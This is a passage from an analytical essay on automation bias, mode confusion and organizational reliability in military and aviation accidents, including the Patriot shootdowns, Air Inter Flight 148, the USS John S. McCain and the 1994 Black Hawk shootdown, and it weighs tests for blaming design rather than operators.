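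The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem. The cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more chances to be talked out of a correct answer, yet they followed wrong advice less often. Their training may be the reason, but the two surveys were three years apart, the civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause.

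The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 percent). The description had no bearing on whether the advice in the experiment was right, though Kahn and colleagues consider the difference a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a system more because it has been tested would have done little to help the Patriot crews, since the Army had tested the Patriot and trained them to trust it.

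The other recent military studies cited, by Lushenko and Sparrow in 2024 and Lushenko in 2025, concern attitudes. Some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. People who express such caution in a survey may behave differently at a console.

### What weakens these effects

In the 1993 experiment, people watched the automation better when its reliability varied. Instructors could create similar variation by adding false tracks to training, without making the weapon itself less reliable. Hawley and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which people performed better when the division of work between person and machine could change during the task than when it was fixed. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, as Kahn and colleagues summarize it, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with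 the machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of the output can increase misplaced trust.

Skill also helps, but it does not remove the problem. In the nine-country survey, people who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right. Yet the National Research Council describes experiments by Riley in which pilots, like college students, continued to rely on automation after it had failed.

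People can also make the opposite mistake to overtrust and reject a machine's good output, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Aegis had made no such identification, but the crew did neglect its accurate data, so telling them to trust automation less would not have helped.

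Laboratory results may understate or overstate how well military crews supervise automation. Crews have more training than most participants and know that a mistake can kill people. But they may also be frightened, and they could die if they ignore a real warning, whereas participants risked nothing by ignoring the AI. Participants in the aircraft survey also had to commit to an answer before they got the advice, and in the easier rounds they had a picture to check it against. A Patriot crew sees the computer's label first and may have no independent way to check it.

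The cadets' estimated rate of 8 percent is far below the 50 percent that the strong form of the claim requires. Over many engagements, however, it would make an accident almost certain, even though most crews would reject a false label. Suppose a classifier mislabeled one in 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003, and each crew that saw a false label had an independent 8 percent chance of accepting it. There would be 41 false labels, and the chance that at least one led to a shootdown would be about 97 percent.

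## Mode confusion in aircraft, ships and weapons

Mode confusion can lead an operator to give a machine the wrong instruction or omit a necessary one. In some simulated situations, airline pilots made such mistakes far more often than the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, so the research on pilots comes closer to supporting the strong form of the design-induced error claim.

### One control, several meanings

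Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares modes to the settings of a universal remote. Someone trying to start a DVD player might press the power button and turn off the television instead, because the remote is set to control the television. The button has several functions because one remote controls several devices. Cockpit controls often have several functions too, because a separate knob for each would take up a lot of space.

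*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system in which the same input has different effects in different modes. A button that always does the same thing cannot cause a mode error, however careless the user is.

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how airline pilots dealt with modes. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they explained that early automated systems had few modes and changed them only on the operator's command. Newer cockpits had many more modes, with indications spread over several displays. The automation could also change modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reached a chosen altitude or was about to leave its safe speed range.

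These indirect changes are the hardest to notice. A pilot who presses a mode button expects the mode to change and can check that it did, but he has no particular reason to check if the mode changes as a side effect of something else. Sarter and Woods gave the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore, India, in 1990. Its "open descent" mode put the engines at idle and ignored any altitude limits the pilots had programmed. Pilots could select this mode deliberately, but it also came on if they chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. At other times, the same turn of the knob would only have changed the altitude setting. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

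### Sixteen pilots out of twenty

Sarter and Woods began by surveying pilots at one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, which had a flight management system that could fly the aircraft automatically along a programmed route. They received 135 replies to 887 questionnaires, and 45 percent of the respondents agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience helped, since two-thirds of the pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed.

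The pilots also described automation surprises, actions by the automation that they had not expected and could not immediately explain. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In another case, an aircraft failed to begin its programmed descent because the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made up for the delay by descending at 6,000 feet per minute. The survey is a good source of examples, but only 15 percent of pilots responded and those with a surprise to report had more reason to reply, so it is a poor guide to how common such surprises were.

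For their next study, Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around these problems. Twenty pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles toward San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners in service, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller while an observer recorded what each pilot did.

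Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the unusual situations were much harder. Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how he would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

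The pilots also had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. When the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though its indications had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

The result for the aborted takeoff meets the 50 percent threshold of the strong form. If the 20 pilots were a random sample, probably between 56 and 94 percent of all such pilots would make the mistake. But the pilots were volunteers who described the procedure instead of carrying it out, and each worked without a real copilot, who might have caught the mistake. Sarter and Woods had chosen situations that pilots found difficult, so the figure applies to one rare event and not to flying in general. They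 tested only one interface, so the study cannot separate the effect of the displays from that of the training.

### Minus 33

On the evening of January 20, 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned a different approach, and the change left them with a lot to do at once. About 45 seconds after they began the descent, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

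The captain had told his copilot that the descent angle would be 3.3 degrees. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the American aviation regulator, pilots set the autopilot's descent with one control, which had two modes and one display window. A pushbutton switched between the modes:

| Mode | Window | Instruction to the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | Descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees |
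| Vertical speed | -33 | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute |

Flight 148 began its descent from 5,000 feet, 11 miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon, and hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, 8.2 miles from the beacon. It lost 2,380 feet over those 2.8 miles. On the intended 3.3-degree slope, an aircraft loses about 350 feet per nautical mile (6,076 feet × tan 3.3°), so Flight 148 should have lost about 980 feet and been at about 4,020, some 1,400 feet higher than it was. At normal approach speed, the crew should have been descending at about 800 feet per minute, but they were descending at 3,300, about four times as fast.

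After investigating for almost two years, a French commission reported in the chapter *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) that the aircraft's vertical speed had settled at 3,300 feet per minute and that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the vertical speed mode. The commission could not establish why. *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew had forgotten to change the mode, had tried and failed to change it, or had set the wrong value. The commission thought a malfunction of the control unit "very improbable," but could not rule one out. In September 1992, a control unit turned out to have a fault that corrupted the chosen value on its way to the autopilot, although the commission doubted that this had happened to Flight 148.

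The crew did not notice the steep descent, whatever its cause. The commission listed the pilots' lapses, including poor communication, omitted callouts and a failure to check height against distance. It also found that the vertical instruments did too little to alert a crew to a wrong setting. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials produced many false alarms.

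Later versions of the display showed the vertical speed as "-3300," which is much harder to mistake for an angle. The commission had recommended unambiguous units, but that recommendation does not prove that the old display caused the crash. In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the commission explained that it based some recommendations on points it could not confirm, because "doubt must be of ultimate benefit to safety." That is a sensible rule for preventing accidents, but an inquiry into blame needs stronger evidence. Comparing how often crews confused the two modes before and after the change would help, but the commission reported too early to do this.

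### A new battery near Kandahar

On December 5, 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies near Kandahar. The bomb killed three Americans and about 25 Afghans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, although the Pentagon first reported far fewer Afghan deaths. Unnamed defense officials told the newspaper that an Air Force controller on the ground had sent the bomber his own coordinates instead of the enemy's. He had changed the battery in his GPS receiver and had not re-entered the target. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own location.

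If this account is right, the controller caused an indirect mode change. When he replaced the battery, the coordinates on the screen changed from the Taliban's position to his own. The two sets of coordinates probably looked alike. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers, so the latitude of a target one kilometer to the north would differ from his by only 0.009 degrees.

StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, adds that he had calculated the position twice, first in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets and then in decimal degrees for the Air Force. He would therefore have expected the second set of numbers to look different from the first, which he had sent minutes earlier, so a change on the screen might not have worried him.

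The officials spoke anonymously while the military was still investigating, and later press reports seem to repeat their account without confirming it. The account also leaves room for operator fault, since a controller should know roughly where he is standing and might have caught the mistake by checking the coordinates against a map. StrategyPage says the Pentagon concluded that troops needed more training with their equipment. The accident did not require a malfunction in the receiver or the bomb, and it could also support a design change, such as having the receiver start with a blank target field.

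### Two consoles on the McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017, had touchscreen consoles for steering and thrust. According to the NTSB's investigation, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble controlling both course and speed, and ordered the thrust controls moved to the next console. The crew also moved the steering there without realizing it. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console. When the crew slowed the ship, the controls for its two propellers were not linked, so at first only the left one slowed. This turned the ship further left, into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died.

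The wheel worked only when its console was in control. The steering system was also in a backup mode that let a person at one console take control without the consent of the person at the other. Sarter and Woods had warned in 1993 that modes are harder to track when several people can change them without everyone's agreement. They added that requiring agreement would increase the work that automation is supposed to reduce, because every input would have to be checked with the whole team.

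The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The Navy's review, which *Machine Failing* quotes, criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. The McCain case is stronger evidence for design-induced error than Kandahar, because official investigators found both the confusing transfer of control and the weak training. Even so, a crew that followed the emergency procedure for a loss of steering might have regained control in time.

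### Looking for traps before an accident

Analysts can look for mode confusion before anyone uses a system. They write one model of how each event changes the machine's state and another of how the operator believes it does. Starting with the two in agreement, a computer tries every possible sequence of events and reports where they diverge. Applied to the GPS receiver, the method would produce something like this:

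| Event | What the receiver displays | What the operator believes it displays |
|---|---|---|
| He enters the target | Target | Target |
| He changes the battery | Own position | Target |
| He reads out the coordinates | Own position | Target |

The search needs a computer because the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with ten two-position switches has 1,024 possible states. If the operator can be wrong about any of the switches, there are about a million pairs of actual and believed states.

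Analysts can also check whether the display looks identical in two states where the same command has different effects. If it does, an operator who missed the change from one state to the other cannot discover it from the display. Such a display is good evidence for a design explanation because it does not depend on how any particular crew behaved.

However, the method would probably have missed the display problem on Flight 148. The displays "-3.3" and "-33" are different, and the mode was also shown beside the number, so a computer would treat the two states as distinguishable even though a busy pilot might overlook a decimal point. Analysts may also leave out events that seem trivial, such as changing a battery. The search may report many harmless mismatches, and it does not estimate how often the dangerous ones will mislead operators.

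The hardest part is modeling what operators believe. Analysts who base the model on the training manual will find only the design problems that would mislead someone who remembers everything in it. In the simulator study, three of the pilots who got the aborted takeoff wrong could later explain how the autothrottle worked. Sarter and Woods called such knowledge "inert" because the pilots had it but did not use it when they needed it.

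### Should a trained operator know the mode?

Professionals are supposed to know their equipment, and most of these systems did indicate their modes. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes an airline association that called on "carriers or their pilots" to prevent common mode errors. Seven weeks before the crash, the Air Inter captain was flying another A320 when it began descending at 5,000 feet per minute, for reasons that investigators never established, and he overrode the autopilot. A critic can reasonably ask why he did not react to a descent of 3,300 feet per minute on the accident flight.

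Experience reduces some of these mistakes. In the simulator, five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate the mode that would follow it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake. The Air Inter captain had 162 hours on the A320 and his copilot 61, so better preparation might have helped them. But if they had too little experience, the airline that paired them shares the responsibility.

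Training is less effective against indirect changes, because an operator can know the rules without knowing that a change has just happened. He has to remember the rule at the right moment and look at the right display, often while doing something else. The director who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready may have fully understood what automatic mode did. The French commission accepted that the Air Inter crew had checked each other's work poorly, but in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) it concluded that similar lapses could recur "whatever the level of training may be."

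The commission's conclusion supports changing the display, but it does not clear the crew. Choosing the wrong mode was an easy mistake that many competent pilots might have made with that control. However, Flight 148 was pitched down abnormally, gaining speed and descending four times too fast, and missing all three signs for most of a minute is harder to excuse. An inquiry would need to know how many other crews, equally busy and with the same instruments, would have missed these signs before attributing that failure to the design as well.

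## Whether better organizations can prevent such accidents

The French commission expected lapses like those of the Strasbourg crew to recur no matter how well airlines trained their pilots. But in the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. If armies could copy these organizations' methods, they might remove errors that their own training and procedures had induced. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that for some systems no organization could do this.

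### A school with a flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described what they had seen aboard American aircraft carriers, mainly the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. By ordinary standards, a carrier should work badly, because many of the crew are about 20 years old, almost all of them leave within forty months, and half the officers change every year. Operations are also so complex that nobody knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, and little of the process is written down.

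The researchers thought the turnover helped because it forced the ship to train people constantly. All but the most junior officers and sailors were teaching someone else while learning their own jobs. Long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships and took their knowledge with them. Newcomers also questioned habits that a stable crew might have stopped noticing.

The best evidence for the value of this training comes from times when the Navy cut it short. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew managed, but the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment.

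Another feature was redundancy, meaning that a second person or device could catch a mistake or take over a task. When an aircraft lands, its tailhook catches a cable connected to an engine that the crew must set for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can tear off, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll into the sea. Separate teams set the four engines by hand, and as many as a dozen people listened to the settings over the communications net. By April 1987, the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a setting error. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of one in a million. But the Navy did not record mistakes that someone corrected in time, so it is unclear from this figure whether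 operators rarely made mistakes or their colleagues were good at catching them.

The ship had a steep hierarchy, but in emergencies and busy periods, the people who knew most about a problem made the decisions. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw danger, and nobody punished him if he was wrong.

Carriers have become much safer, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to their organization. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those counts cover all naval aviation and are not adjusted for fleet size or hours flown. The Navy also made equipment changes during this period, such as introducing angled flight decks and better landing aids.

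### Having the bubble

In Navy slang, an officer "has the bubble" when he can combine all the information reaching him into one picture of the situation. *trapped in net* (2014), an online review of a later book by Rochlin, explains that this takes constant access to the information and an almost intuitive way of absorbing it. It adds that the Navy limited shifts to two hours so that officers would not "lose the bubble." The idea is close to situation awareness, but here one person holds the whole picture, and maintaining it is a recognized job.

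On the carriers Rochlin studied, the tactical action officer combined the information and had the bubble for the ship's defense. Rochlin found little sign in the record of the Vincennes inquiry that anyone had it. He concluded that the tactical action officer on the Vincennes had become one more source of information, and that the captain had become "an authority rather than an expert."

The comparison is uneven because Rochlin had watched carrier crews only in training and exercises, never in combat, and knew the Vincennes crew only from an inquiry into the shootdown. Fogarty's investigators were not looking for a bubble, so someone may have had one even though their record doesn't show it. The Vincennes also belonged to the same Navy as the carriers, with the same rotation of officers and corps of chiefs. If those practices produced reliability by themselves, the cruiser should have been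 reliable too.

Authority also shifted on the Vincennes, with bad results. According to Rochlin, the real leadership in air defense passed from an inexperienced officer to the more junior tactical information coordinator, who was wrong about the altitude. Junior sailors on a flight deck can use their special authority only to stop operations, and in peacetime an unnecessary stop does little harm. The coordinator, by contrast, was pushing his captain toward firing. An air defense unit could adopt the carriers' rule and let anyone halt an engagement, but if the missile is real, halting could get the crew killed.

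### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called an accident "normal" if it was inevitable given the nature of the system, even if it was rare. Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which means a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time or slack to recover. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage, because people either have time to work out what has gone wrong or already know what to do.

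The F/A-18 shootdown has both properties. If radar interference created the false track, neighboring batteries were affecting each other without their crews' knowledge. In automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers then led directly to a launch.

Perrow doubted that safety devices could prevent such accidents, because they add parts and create new interactions. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. The Patriot commanders' decision to keep launchers on standby was also a precaution that created a new risk, because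 it made the batteries' mode easier to forget.

Normal accident theory, like the design explanation, implies that blaming the operator is usually a mistake, but it gives less reason to expect that better design will prevent accidents. A better display might prevent one kind of error, but the system could still be complex and tightly coupled enough to produce others. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

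Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that complexity and coupling increase risk, but they reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They write that Perrow treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, although engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, work in separate sectors with limited handoffs between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a mistake need not cause a collision.

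Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow rated whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened. If he did, his argument is partly circular, because the ratings are supposed to explain the accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that his ratings predict accidents poorly, since airliners rank high on both properties but rarely crash, while mining ranks fairly low and has always been dangerous.

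Deaths in mines are a weak test of Perrow's theory, because he was trying to explain accidents that come from unexpected interactions, and a mine can kill many people through simple, familiar hazards such as falling rock. A fair test would count only the kind of accident he was trying to explain, and would have independent raters judge each system's design without knowing its accident record.

### Peacetime carriers

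Leveson and her colleagues were at least as critical of the high-reliability researchers. Dulac and colleagues first attacked the definition of high reliability. Karlene Roberts, a Berkeley researcher (not the Roberts who advised Dotterway's thesis), had proposed asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, the organization was highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues replied that almost any organization passes this test, because one can imagine a failure at every moment. The Patriot force of 2003 would pass easily, since it had a chance to shoot down a friendly aircraft on about 41,000 coalition flights and did so twice.

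They also argue that the researchers were wrong to treat aircraft carriers as a counterexample to Perrow. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather or divert an aircraft that could not land. This slack made the system less tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory would predict its good safety record. Safety also conflicted with few other goals, because the main purpose of a peacetime flight was to train people and bring the aircraft back. In war, a carrier must also launch strikes on time.

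The objection that combat conditions undermine reliability is sound, but Dulac and colleagues support it with poor evidence, citing the Vincennes shootdown and the grounding of the Enterprise. The Vincennes was not a carrier. The Enterprise was, but it hit Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during an exercise rather than in combat. Rochlin and colleagues suggested that the exercise, a difficult one that combined parts of what were usually two, may have been partly to blame. The grounding is therefore better evidence of the risks of overloaded training than of the effects of combat.

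The high-reliability researchers made statements about complexity that seem to conflict. Dulac and colleagues, who are among their critics, quote a 1991 article by La Porte and Consolini, which says that people in these organizations know "almost everything technical" about their work. If so, the work is not complex in Perrow's sense. But the 1987 article says that nobody can know all the tasks on a carrier. Both statements can be true if sailors understand their own jobs thoroughly but nobody fully understands how the jobs fit together. In that case, carriers may be more complex than the critics allow, though this does not make them tightly coupled.

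The third objection, which matters most for air defense, rests on Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. Setting the arresting gear reliably is safe because the Navy knows the right setting for each aircraft in advance. A Patriot crew cannot know in advance which targets labeled as missiles really are missiles, so firing promptly at every one would be reliable but unsafe.

The researchers had anticipated part of this criticism in 1987, when they wrote that the trade-off between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime and that the Navy then has to take some risks. They also noted that air traffic controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safety, while carriers operate close to them. This agrees with the critics' point about air traffic control but does not settle how carriers would perform if they could no longer delay a flight.

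Karlene Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, later answered the complaint about definitions with a list that Rochlin had published in 1993. An organization belongs in the category if, among other things, it must be highly reliable to be allowed to continue, cannot easily trade safety for capacity, and avoids learning by trial and error because the first error could leave no chance to try again. These criteria are clearer than a count of disasters that did not happen, but they mostly describe organizations that need to be reliable, whether or not they succeed. Roberts also denied that redundancy or technology alone made these organizations safe, and credited a culture in which people stay alert to what they may be missing.

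Roberts conceded two larger problems. The team had studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, without examining the whole, and most research in the field still begins by choosing organizations that seem reliable. The second problem is serious because, although carriers train constantly and have few accidents, organizations with many accidents may train constantly too, and nobody can tell without studying them. The carrier studies had no comparison like the one Chapanis could make between aircraft with confusing controls and the C-47.

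### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds. An Air Force AWACS radar plane, whose crew was supposed to control the airspace, was overhead. No computer selected the targets, and the F-15 pilots fired the missiles themselves, so the case shows that an organization can lead competent people into a fatal mistake even without automated weapons.

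Under the written rules, no aircraft was to enter the zone until fighters had searched it, but Army helicopters regularly went in first. All aircraft were supposed to switch to a different IFF code and radio frequency inside the zone, but the Black Hawks kept the ones they had used in Turkey, as helicopter crews usually did. The F-15 pilots therefore did not get the expected reply to their IFF query and could not hear the helicopters on the radio. An encrypted IFF query also failed, for reasons investigators never fully established. The lead pilot flew past and took the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq used. His wingman reported only that he saw two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation. The AWACS crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighters.

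Scott Snook, an Army officer who taught at West Point, analyzed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He found no single failure large enough to explain it, and proposed the idea of practical drift, the slow movement of local habits away from written rules. He described it as a sequence of four states, which vary in how closely the units depend on each other and in what guides their behavior:

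| State | Dependence between units | What guides behavior | In northern Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Written rules | Planners write rules for a dangerous, crowded zone |
| Engineered | Loose | Written rules | Units follow rules that daily work seldom requires |
| Applied | Loose | Local habits | Helicopter crews keep one code and one frequency |
| Failed | Tight | Local habits | Fighters and helicopters meet unexpectedly |

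In the third state, the habits are sensible. Helicopters and fighters rarely affected each other, so helicopter crews lost nothing by staying on the frequency they knew, and uneventful flights confirmed that this was fine. The danger was that each unit changed its own habits while assuming that the others still followed the rules. When the F-15 pilots met two helicopters that weren't transmitting the right code, they relied on a rule that the Army crews had stopped following.

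This habit is good evidence for a latent condition, because many crews shared it over a long period before anyone fired. Different crews in the two Black Hawks would probably have used the same code. Drift explains less about the visual identification, in which the lead pilot mistook two American helicopters for Hinds. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and the fighter pilots had little training in recognizing helicopters. But their orders required an identification, and an inquiry could still ask whether a competent pilot would have made another pass.

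Snook's account poses a problem for the high-reliability researchers, who had admired people for learning things on the job that were in no manual. Carrier crews also work by habits that differ from ship to ship. But the people who depend on a habit on a carrier share a deck and a communications net, and a dozen listeners will notice a wrong setting within seconds. The Army and Air Force crews over Iraq worked from different bases under largely separate commands, so nobody who relied on the helicopters' code was in a position to notice that it was wrong.

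Leveson analyzed the same accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as a problem of control. In her method, an analyst first identifies the safety constraints, such as keeping fighters from attacking friendly aircraft, and then works out who was supposed to enforce each one. Each person acts on a mental model of the situation and needs feedback to keep it accurate. The fighter pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area, while the helicopter crews believed the AWACS was watching over them. On the AWACS, different controllers handled the helicopters and the fighters, and neither made sure the fighter pilots knew about the helicopters.

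The two analyses largely agree on what happened, but Leveson's is more useful for prevention. Snook explains why habits drift in any organization with long quiet periods. If he is right, ordering everyone to follow the rules will work only until the next quiet period. Leveson's method can identify missing feedback, such as a regular check by the fighters' commanders of which codes the helicopters were actually using. Both analysts worked backward from a disaster, though, so they already knew which of hundreds of small departures from the rules had mattered.

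### What stands in the way at a Patriot battery

Hawley judges that Patriot units are not high-reliability organizations, in large part because of the Army's personnel practices, including its cuts in crew experience and training after 1991. After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like the shootdowns in training, and taught operators to question the computer's labels. However, Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and still fell short of what research on expertise suggests such a complex job needs.

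Turnover makes this worse, because a crew that is just becoming competent loses members and has to start again. Rochlin and colleagues cite a study of the Army that found that constantly adding new soldiers could leave a unit repeating its training cycle and performing badly in evaluations. Carriers also have very high turnover, but they may cope better because experienced chiefs teach the newcomers and teaching is part of nearly everyone's daily work. If so, the Army could improve its crews without keeping every soldier in the same post for years, but it would need enough experts to do the teaching. *Machine Failing* adds that both Perrow's theory and high-reliability research tend to neglect causes of accidents that lie in how armed forces buy and develop software, which a battery commander cannot change.

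Even an excellent organization might not get the same results with a Patriot as with an aircraft carrier. Carrier crews set the arresting gear by hand, 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day, and quickly find out whether they set it correctly. Patriot operators rarely see a false track, so they have far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising such a system, and that expecting them to supervise it reliably was in many respects unreasonable.

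## How the explanation can be tested, and how it fares on recent shootdowns

Hawley came to suspect that no crew can supervise such a weapon reliably. If he is right, a researcher can blame the design for almost any mistaken shootdown. Critics object that this explanation cannot be disproved, because investigators who already know the outcome can always find a design flaw that seems to have caused it.

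Researchers have already stretched the explanation to cover opposite mistakes. When Patriot crews accepted false information from their computer, researchers blamed a design that encouraged trust. They also blamed the design when the Vincennes crew neglected true information from its computer. Researchers may have been right both times, but they need to say what evidence would have proved them wrong.

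Investigators who examine many features of a weapon will usually find one that looks relevant to an accident by chance. If they examine 50 features that did not contribute to the accident, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking relevant, the probability that at least one will look relevant is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened, makes this worse. Hawley accused an Army board of this bias for recommending a reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown. But a researcher who knows that a crew fired at a friendly aircraft can just as easily exaggerate how obvious the flaws in the crew's console were.

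### What would count against it

Advocates can answer the objection by saying in advance which findings would weaken their case. Four tests do this:

| Test | Finding that supports a design explanation | Finding that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Most comparable crews would have made the same mistake | Most would have avoided it |
| Recurrence | Other crews had made similar mistakes with the same equipment | Many crews had faced the same situation without trouble |
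| Prediction | Someone had described the mistake and its cause beforehand | Earlier warnings were about something else |
| Redesign | The mistake becomes rarer when only the design changes | It is as common as before |

The substitution test comes from Neil Johnston, and Reason recommends it in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. Investigators imagine replacing the person who erred with someone of comparable qualifications and experience, and ask whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have made a similar mistake. This second test, like British Airways' test of the prudent employee, is much easier to pass than the first, because a peer who would probably have avoided the mistake still could not be sure of it.

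In Reason's flowchart for judging unsafe acts, someone who fails the substitution test may still have made a "system-induced error" rather than been negligent, if the cause was poor training, poor selection or inexperience. An inquiry should therefore imagine a replacement crew with the same training when it is judging the crew, and one with better training when it is judging the trainers.

The test is also only a thought experiment, and the people who answer it already know what happened. A fairer version would put other crews in a simulator without telling them what to expect and count how many fired.

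The recurrence test uses real events, but earlier mistakes mean little without the number of times crews could have made them. A clean record is also weak evidence for a design if the dangerous situation rarely arose. For the prediction test, a warning should be dated, public and specific enough to be wrong. The redesign test is the most direct, but armed forces tend to change equipment, training and rules together after an accident, which makes it hard to tell which change worked.

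### What Hawley had written by 1994

Hawley says he passed the prediction test. In 1992, after failing to persuade Patriot's developers to be cautious with automatic mode, he summarized the research on automation in a paper called *The Human Side of Automation*. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" during the war.

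However, the paper was not published until 2005, after the shootdowns and Hawley's investigation of them, so outsiders cannot easily check what the 1992 version contained. The warrant officer also already knew what had happened when he read it. A general warning about inattentive operators can seem remarkably precise to someone who has just spent months investigating an accident that fits it.

A better check is a report that the Army published nine years before the war. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, described work he had done between October 1992 and September 1993. Several of its warnings resemble what investigators found after 2003:

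| Warning in the 1994 report | What happened in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Operators can easily lose track of the automation's mode | The tactical director apparently overlooked that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| Military users train for automated systems much as they did for manual ones | Crews learned rote drills |
| Operators with less to do lose situation awareness and react slowly | The Tornado crew lacked a wider picture, but largely because its communications equipment had not arrived |
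| Operators' skills decay without practice | Crews were inexperienced, so many had little skill to lose |

The match on modes is impressive, but Hawley took the point from another researcher and was discussing a future system in which operators could change the level of automation during a battle. He also complained that Patriot operators played a perfunctory part in semi-automatic mode, which gave decision makers a false impression of human control. He later made a similar point by distinguishing real from nominal control.

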